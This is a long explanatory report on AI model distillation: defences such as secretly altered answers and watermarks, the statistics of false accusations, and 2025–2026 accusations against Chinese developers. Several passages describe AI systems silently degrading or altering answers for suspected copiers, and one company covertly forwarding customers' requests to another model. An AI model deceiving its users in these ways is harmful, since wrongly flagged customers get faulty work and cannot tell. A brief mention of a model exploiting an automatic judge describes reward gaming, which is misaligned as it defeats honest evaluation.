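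In this design the provider alters only the answers of users it has flagged as malicious, so other customers are unaffected. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed a detector that could do the flagging. When they altered half of the training answers or fewer, as if the detector had missed the rest, the students did about as well as before. The damage became pronounced only when they altered at least 75 per cent. They didn't measure the harm to honest users whom a detector flags by mistake. They found that the defence survived simple rewording, but a copier willing to spend more could largely undo it.

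### Marks that survive training

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to detect it, for example with a watermark. A watermark is a statistical bias in a model's choice of words that only the holder of a secret key can measure. In one common version, the key splits the vocabulary of tokens (words or parts of words) into "green" and "red" halves, and the split changes with the preceding words. The software then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 500 will be green, with a standard deviation of 16. Unmarked text would contain 560 or more green tokens less than once in 10,000 times, but a reader would not notice the difference.

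Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a student trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark's bias in word choice. *TextSeal* (2026) tested this by having a teacher write mathematical reasoning with three different watermarks and with none, then training students on each set, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the researchers checked the students' word choices against the key, they found that the bias had carried over. The marked text taught the students about as well as the unmarked text did, and all of them improved on the original model's GSM8K score of 64.5 per cent by 10 to 15 per cent. Savani and colleagues note that such a watermark also preserves the teacher's accuracy.

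*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses "fingerprint" to mean a mark in a text that is meant to identify models trained on it. Its test gives a p-value, an upper limit on the chance that a student model with no fingerprint would look as suspicious as the one under investigation. To check this limit, the team compared 100 students trained on fingerprinted answers with 100 trained on ordinary ones, and warned that real investigations won't involve equal numbers of each.

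Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, ten of which learned from the protected teacher, and accuses every model with a p-value of 1 per cent or less. Even if the test identifies all ten, the investigator will also accuse about ten of the other 990, so about half of the accusations will be false. At a 5 per cent threshold, more than four in five will be false.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) offers a test that needs only a model's answers. The paper reports trying 100 keys on 65 combinations of innocent model and temperature setting, and the share that the test wrongly flagged matched the threshold the researchers had chosen. This was after they removed patterns they attributed to the task itself, which any model doing that task might show.

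A watermark with a low average rate of false accusations can still have individual keys that wrongly flag many models. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) describes a watermark that produced no false accusations among ten independently trained models, each tested with its own key. With so few models, the true rate could be as high as 25.89 per cent. When the researchers tried 100 keys on every model, 98 never flagged an innocent one, but one key flagged 18 of 30. A provider uses one key for everyone, so it has to test that particular key on many innocent models before it accuses anybody.

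### Why resemblance is not proof

The bad key wrongly flagged so many models because independently trained models resemble one another. Under a fixed key, those in that study gave almost the same pattern of scores, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. An investigator relying on similarity alone would have concluded that they had copied each other.

Language models can be similar even when neither copied the other. Developers train them on much of the same web text and many of the same public datasets, and two models distilled from the same open-weight model will resemble each other even if their developers worked independently. Similarity is also symmetrical, so it can't show which of two models came first. A secret watermark avoids some of these problems, because a model is unlikely to acquire a particular random bias by accident.

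Even a genuine watermark shows only that the student model was trained on marked text, not how the developer got that text. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, trained students on publicly posted ChatGPT conversations, and any watermark in those conversations would have passed to the students. To show that a developer broke a provider's terms, an investigator also needs evidence of who made the requests, such as account records.

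### Altering answers in secret

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI advised American developers to do something close to what Ngo and Chattopadhyay had in mind. The most striking recommendation, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, is that providers subtly alter their responses to "high-confidence" malicious requests without telling the user. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes gentler steps for cases of mere suspicion. Providers can limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct information by a different path, vary the style, or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to outputs, which can reduce accuracy, and say providers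 should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

The argument for changing a model's outputs secretly is that a refusal or a ban tells copiers they have been caught, and they can return with new accounts. Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that a copier who notices nothing keeps paying for data and discovers the problem only after training on it. This works only if the copier doesn't notice the changes, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for overlooking whether they can be detected.

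Defences against distillation can harm honest customers. In October 2026 Anthropic said that its new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million honest ones would still trigger the safeguards. Honest customers can be affected even when detection is correct. Anthropic has described a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Altering every response sent to those accounts would also alter the answers of people who weren't copying the model.

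In June 2026, after researchers criticised a silent safeguard in its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's notice referred to safeguards for "frontier LLM development", although WinBuzzer (2026), which quoted it, described the silent version as a way of degrading answers to suspected distillers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that suspected distillation already had a visible fallback. It objects that the line between forbidden and ordinary AI research is blurry, and that Anthropic's filters had a history of flagging harmless requests. These objections apply to both safeguards.

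A customer who sees a fallback notice can complain, rephrase the request or go to another provider. If the answer is silently altered instead, the customer may use faulty code or unknowingly publish a measurement of the wrong model. Informing evaluators protects some of those measurements but does not help other customers. Following the advice to alter only high-confidence cases makes such mistakes rarer but no easier to discover.

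The measured benefits are small by comparison. In Jiang's tests, changes that kept the answers correct barely affected the student. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style changes typically lowered its accuracy by about a tenth, until a determined copier acted to counter them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that even technical measures that substantially raise the cost of distillation or lower the quality of the copies are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. On this evidence, a visible fallback to a weaker model is the better default, because it withholds the strongest answers from a copier and lets a wrongly flagged customer see that something has changed.

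## Learning from published outputs and methods without querying the model

Falling back to a weaker model protects a provider only against people who send it requests. Without sending any, a developer can train on text that a rival model's users have published, copy methods its makers have described, or see what the model can do and try to match it.

### AI-written text on the web

Language models get most of their general knowledge from web pages, and language models now write many of those pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They ran one AI-text detector on every page and a second on the English ones. They corrected for detector errors by estimating the false alarm rate from pages that predate ChatGPT and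 the miss rate from texts of known origin. After these corrections, about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
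| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Best-connected 0.001% of sites | 11.6% |
| Least-connected 90% of sites | 27.5% |

These figures count pages rather than words, and a page that a model only polished counts in full. A developer who favours well-connected or institutional sites will collect less model-written text than the average suggests. Earlier estimates for individual sites, collected in *Machines in the Crowd* (2025), also vary widely: roughly 40 per cent of news contributions on Medium and Quora, more than 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles, and about 2.5 per cent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

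In pre-training, a web page that contains a question and ChatGPT's answer affects the model in the same way as an example in a distiller's dataset, because the training loss is the same. But the developer hasn't chosen the question and often can't tell which model wrote the answer. Collections of shared chats, such as the ShareGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used, are a purer source of model outputs.

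### What DeepSeek told its reviewers

DeepSeek had to address this kind of exposure when it submitted its R1 work to *Nature*. Media reports in January 2025 had suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was there.

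The supplement to the 2025 Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* is consistent with that account and more specific. DeepSeek writes that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which may have indirectly given the model knowledge from other powerful models. It denies intentionally adding synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training.

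DeepSeek does not estimate how much of this text there was. The base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so if OpenAI's models had written one token in 10,000, they would have written about 1.5 billion tokens, ten times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used.

One denial covers pre-training and the other covers reasoning examples. R1's fine-tuning also used about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, and neither denial covers where those came from. DeepSeek reused some of them from an earlier model. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check either denial, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats the company's wording without adding independent evidence. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any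 publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought, based on other laboratories' replications, that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

### Models that misname their maker

Some models name a rival company when asked who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did so. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some gave different names in response to different prompts. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts to test whether models identify themselves consistently, found that most of the mistaken models named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

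*Just Ask* suggests that data from these prominent companies dominates the text developers use for fine-tuning. That may be right, but a name can reach a model in several ways. The developer may have queried the rival, downloaded a public dataset that someone else made with the rival's model, built on open weights, or crawled the web. In a related confusion, a model directs users to another company's documentation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes this to general training data that mentions popular services. Some of the names may be inventions, such as Baidu's ERNIE naming "OpenCore AI".

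A model that gives another model's name as its own is therefore fair evidence that its training data included text by or about the named model. The wrong name is poor evidence that the developer queried the named model or broke its terms, and no evidence that the developer's model gained any ability. A correct name means even less, because developers can easily filter out wrong names, as one team did when it removed "identity leaks" from DeepSeek-V3.2's answers.

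### What o1's release revealed

Seeing a rival succeed can help a developer even if the rival publishes no method, because it shows which problems are worth the effort. The attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1 show how far this help goes. On 8 October 2024, 26 days after o1's release, a Shanghai Jiao Tong group published its first *O1 Replication Journey* report. The group knew what OpenAI said o1 could do, but not how OpenAI had trained it or on what data, and it could not see o1's complete outputs.

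Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) had to guess the unpublished parts of o1's method. They supposed that o1 had learned from whole explorations, including wrong turns and corrections, and not just from finished solutions. To imitate this, they built trees of possible solution steps, used a process reward model (a model that scores each step) to guide the search, and turned the results into long written solutions. A small mathematics model trained on only 327 of these solutions scored about 8 per cent higher on MATH-500 than versions trained on direct solutions. They believed they had found the most important component of o1, but they could not check this because o1's method was secret.

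About six weeks later, Huang and colleagues, from the same group, got much better results by distilling o1-mini. They wrote that undisclosed distillation was widespread among groups claiming to have reproduced o1. If so, those groups' successes are weak evidence of what a developer can achieve knowing only that o1 exists.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried process rewards and tree search, but neither worked at scale. It found individual reasoning steps hard to define and judge, and expected a model to learn to exploit an automatic judge it was trained against. Tree search works well in chess, where the possible moves are limited, but there are vastly more ways to continue a text. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. This raised the score of R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent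 on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the other methods useless.

Even with the simple method, DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Knowing that someone else has succeeded gives a developer good reason to persist after such failures and try a larger model, though we can only guess whether o1 had that effect on DeepSeek.

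Stronger evidence for the effect comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined nine models of that type. It concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build one, but lacked an understanding of how useful it would be and how predictably larger models improve. The study ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up other developers, ahead of donated computing power and free training software.

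### Reproducing R1 from a paper

DeepSeek gave other developers much more to work with in January 2025, when it released R1's weights and a paper explaining the training. The central step is short enough to copy from a page. The model writes 16 answers to each question, software gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the training strengthens or weakens each answer according to how it compares with the others:

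$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.433) gives each right answer about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The full method also rewards correct formatting. It doesn't need solutions written by people or other models.

Groups trying to reproduce R1 therefore knew the method and could study the finished model, but had to assemble their own questions because DeepSeek kept its training data private. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, calls R1 the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model and reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed its recipe. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, lists projects including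 Code-R1, which adapted the approach to programming, and DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers rated on par with OpenAI's o3-mini.

Reproductions also test the original claims. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in training, when R1-Zero suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it reconsidered its work. The survey lists a pilot study arguing that there may be no such moment.

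### Papers, weights, products and people

Researchers have measured the speed of only some of these channels. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had built Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within 7 months of GPT-3's publication. The first openly released model of equal quality was OPT-175B, a deliberate replica that Meta published after 23 months. Until then, most developers who matched GPT-3 did so through incremental research, meaning small changes to existing methods. Afterwards, downloading became the main route, because more people could obtain OPT-175B's weights than had trained such a model.

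The study also estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million for OPT-175B, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, and that the core team had 11 people rather than 25. Much of the saving came from better chips, and some of the rest came from published methods and software. The 7 and 23 months are not a fair comparison of the channels, however, because DeepMind was trying to build a better model for itself and Meta was trying to build a copy for others.

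The study excluded espionage and staff leaks, which did not seem to have mattered for these models, so it does not compare hiring with reading papers. Hiring probably does bring in know-how that papers leave out, such as how to rescue a failing training run. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that firms gain technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from knowledgeable employers, and that restrictions on changing jobs reduce what firms can learn from outside. The evidence covers inventors and engineers in general, and the paper extends the argument to AI staff.

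Leading companies can also keep their advances to themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with modest resources catch up with the frontier, assuming that efficiency improvements reach everyone. It concedes that secrecy could slow this considerably, but argues that these developers would still catch up eventually if some progress is shared.

### Exposure or independent discovery

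A researcher can measure what a student model gains from purchased answers by training a second copy without them. Researchers can't isolate the effect of published knowledge this way, because every serious developer reads the same papers and crawls much the same web. If two laboratories release similar models a few months apart, one may have learned from the other, or both may have followed the same earlier research once the necessary chips became affordable.

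Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published its GPT-3 paper and the research on scale behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery about 6 months later, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. That range is wide enough that publication may have hardly mattered or may have saved rivals a year and a half.

DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B leaves a similar doubt. The base model was older than o1, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning, but it may have learned from ChatGPT's answers, which had been spreading across the web for almost two years by then. The supplement also leaves unclear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's release or only used a model that predated it. DeepSeek probably found the method independently if the experiment came first, but o1's success may have prompted it if the experiment came later. Only DeepSeek's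 dated records could settle the question.

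## What companies, agencies and journalists have reported since 2025

Model providers keep dated logs of the requests that customers send. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used those logs to accuse other developers of unauthorised distillation, and the American government has repeated and extended the accusations. The public has mostly seen conclusions and totals rather than the logs themselves.

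### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation, but Data Center Dynamics noted that it had provided no proof. According to the South China Morning Post, the accusation covered both R1 and V3, the base model for R1. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had seen large amounts of data leave in late 2024 through OpenAI developer accounts that they believed were connected to DeepSeek. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that Sacks was describing OpenAI's evidence, so his statement did not independently confirm the accusation.

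OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026, in a letter to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The News International quoted OpenAI's claim that "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" had found ways round its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Customers routinely use code to collect answers through an API, so the accusation depends on whether DeepSeek's staff were involved and hid their involvement. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI linked most distillation to China and some to Russia. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quoted OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. DeepSeek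 and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Commentators soon treated the accusation as established. Just Security, citing the American companies' disclosures, wrote that it was "now clear" that engineering alone did not explain China's apparent efficiency gains. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, described the letter as new evidence. Yusuf Mahmood told the same House committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, citing a paper in which DeepSeek described using outside data. These accounts add little to OpenAI's own claims, because the first two repeat the accusers and DeepSeek's use of outside data does not show that it copied OpenAI.

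### Google's unnamed copiers

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's letter. It describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It reported that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

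Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming a company or country. It said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Its evidence therefore suggests that the practice is wider than the dispute with China implies. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the document a self-assessment in which Google is both victim and hero.

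### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also used the announcement to defend American limits on chip exports, arguing that people had wrongly taken the Chinese companies' rapid progress as a sign that the limits did not work.

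In June, Anthropic wrote to senators and White House officials about Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the letter blamed operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory and described nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The operators had concentrated on software engineering and on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Techzine cautioned that the campaign may not have succeeded, because Anthropic's newest models can be deliberately unhelpful to suspected distillers.

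The third set of figures is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Period counted | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
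| June | Alibaba | April to June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges. Adding the June figure would count some of Alibaba's exchanges twice, because the periods overlap. The totals also don't reliably show which company was most active. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate if Moonshot's count covers all of May, June and July. On an average day, DeepSeek sent more exchanges than Anthropic had attributed to that company's entire earlier campaign.

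Some of the growth may come from better detection. Anthropic says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, July would account for at most 93 million of the 151 million exchanges, leaving at least 58 million in May and June, twice what the June letter reported for April to June. Anthropic must have either attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter or stopped counting for the letter well before the end of June.

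### Customers whose requests went to Claude

The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of misleading their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period. It says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and drew training data from them. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers who used its models through other companies' coding tools.

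According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave customers Claude's answers. Most of this traffic to Claude began when a free trial of a MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material from developers abroad.

Customers may not have known where their data went. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance records of one person. An operator working with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live database credentials through DeepSeek. Anthropic thinks the practices are probably inconsistent with privacy law, though it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic also examined these conversations, so an American company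 read material from people who had chosen a Chinese provider.

Forwarding makes some measurements of the Chinese models unreliable. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service during those ten days may have been testing Claude. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so a tester can avoid the problem by running the model independently. A company might forward requests to give customers better answers or to use fewer of its own chips, so a forwarded request is not necessarily an attempt at distillation.

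Anthropic's two remaining cases concern the trade in transcripts. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax wanted the transcripts for training. The service didn't offer MiniMax's own models, which supports that inference, but profit from reselling is another possible motive.

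### The American government's accusations

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April 2026 accusing mostly China-based actors of such campaigns. Defense One (2026) quoted the memo's concession that models built by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they appear comparable on selected tests and cost far less. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

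The fullest official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI) of sending American models millions of requests since at least late 2024 and collecting billions of tokens in reply, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also urge providers to alter the answers they give suspected copiers.

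The advisory is most specific about DeepSeek, but its dates for that case are inconsistent. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those twelve models came out.

| Models on the advisory's list for DeepSeek | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 |
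| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact OpenAI product names and probably refer to later variants.

The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 until the end of that year. FDD mentions developers who claimed the R1 update drew on Gemini. But later versions explain only part of the list, because three of the teacher models came out in August or September, after the period in which the agencies say the distillation took place. Either the period or the list is wrong. The list is therefore evidence mainly about DeepSeek's later models. Of the models it names clearly,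 only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have been used to train the original R1, which caused the initial alarm.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The agencies accuse Moonshot of using 18 American models, including GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI releases with open weights under a permissive licence. Anyone can run that model without an OpenAI account, so the list seems to include some models that Moonshot was allowed to distil.

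The most serious claim about Moonshot is that it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed* reports that Kratsios had made the same claim in July, saying only that the government had information. Anthropic's September report does not confirm it. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which wanted help with cybersecurity tasks and gave up when Fable's safeguards interfered. Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. The government may have had other evidence about Fable, but it has not published any.

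### Replies from China

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported in the state-run Global Times that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and promised countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Most of this response defends distillation in general and does not address the fraudulent accounts.

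Chen and Li also objected that the advisory offered no evidence. This is largely fair for DeepSeek, because the agencies name models, dates and skills but identify no accounts and include no sample requests.

Chinese officials took a softer position in private. Reuters reported that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, so at least some of them probably come close to the line between the two.

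DeepSeek has given the most specific denial on record of any accused company, in its reply to *Nature*'s referees. The denial covered OpenAI's reasoning examples but left open where R1's other fine-tuning data came from. The agencies' advisory lists legal work, creative writing and question answering among the skills that DeepSeek allegedly took, so both accounts could be true of the original R1. The denial also does not cover the exchanges that Anthropic counted in 2026, long after R1's release.

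### Evidence that does not come from the accusers

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents written by Chinese organisations. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers and training smaller Qwen models on them. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to organise such work. Other documents showed that companies were developing software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the training material.

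These records are better evidence than the accusations in that anyone can read the papers. They show that Chinese developers, including one of the accused companies, openly trained on American models' answers. They don't show that these developers used fraudulent accounts. They also don't show that the answers were used to train the companies' leading models, since the papers Reuters described concern smaller ones. The Chinese government documents in the review encourage distillation for use in industry, but none instructs companies to distil American models.

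The clearest admission on the American side is Musk's testimony about xAI. He gave it under cross-examination, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, and OpenAI cited it when announcing that it was withdrawing its models from Cursor, a coding tool. Because the testimony could be used against Musk's own company, it carries more weight than a rival's accusation. It also complicates the advisory, which counts xAI's Grok models among the victims. If DeepSeek did train on Grok 4, it may have picked up some of what xAI had taken from OpenAI.

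### How a provider decides who is responsible

Before a provider can show that a company distilled its model, it has to establish that many accounts belong to one operator. Anthropic found that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated rhythm. According to Help Net Security, the agencies tell providers to look for use that continues day and night without pause and for new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. Signs like these indicate automation or shared accounts, but a reseller with thousands of ordinary customers would produce some of them too.

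Identifying the operator requires other evidence. For its February accusations, Anthropic compared internet addresses and examined metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. It used metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

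This is a reasonable basis for suspicion, and Anthropic expresses high confidence. But different companies use the same resellers. Some of the accounts Anthropic assigned to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it may have attributed a few exchanges to the wrong company. A researcher's account also doesn't by itself show that the employer ordered the work, though private curiosity is unlikely to explain thousands of coordinated accounts.

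The provider must also show that the purpose was training. Anthropic points to prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times with small variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but this is weaker evidence because any heavy user might want the newest model. The best evidence comes from companies that used Claude to build their own training systems, since the purpose of those requests is much clearer than that of a long series of mathematics questions. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor the training runs.

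Outsiders can check very little of this. Product plans and staff profiles are public, but the logs that Anthropic matched to them are not. In February Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the announcement contained summaries and one sample prompt, which Anthropic described as an approximation of the real ones. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the full logs, because publishing them would expose customers' data and help copiers avoid detection, but an independent auditor could examine them in confidence. Outsiders can test the open weights of the accused companies' models, but a resemblance to Claude would not show who had queried it.

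### Why a count of exchanges does not measure an effect

Many exchanges in these totals produced no answer for a student model to learn from. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Another company sent more than 12,000 trial requests, the vast majority of which failed. An agent working on a single programming task may send dozens of requests, so a million exchanges could represent far fewer completed tasks.

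Developers also discard much of the data they collect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only about one example in sixty, and their student model still improved greatly, while the model that Gudibande and colleagues trained on a much larger collection learned mostly style. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could therefore have mattered more than MiniMax's 13 million, or neither may have mattered much.

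The agencies nevertheless write that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, and perhaps what they were willing to pay for it, but the exchange counts cannot show whether the data explain the companies' progress.

Only a controlled comparison could measure the effect. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also now states that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models, whereas in February it called them "unlikely" to survive. The September report gives no scores for either finding and does not identify the student models, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were or whether Qwen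 or Kimi would have gained as much.

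## How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can bring significant gains, but a gain in an experiment doesn't show how far behind the accused developers would be without it. Suppose a Chinese model trails the best American one by seven months, and would have trailed by ten if its developer had never trained on American models' outputs. Distillation would then account for three months of progress. Although testers can measure the current gap, nobody has measured how large it would be without distillation.

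A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters named none of these sources, and neither side gave a measurement. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside".

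### Whether the gap has narrowed

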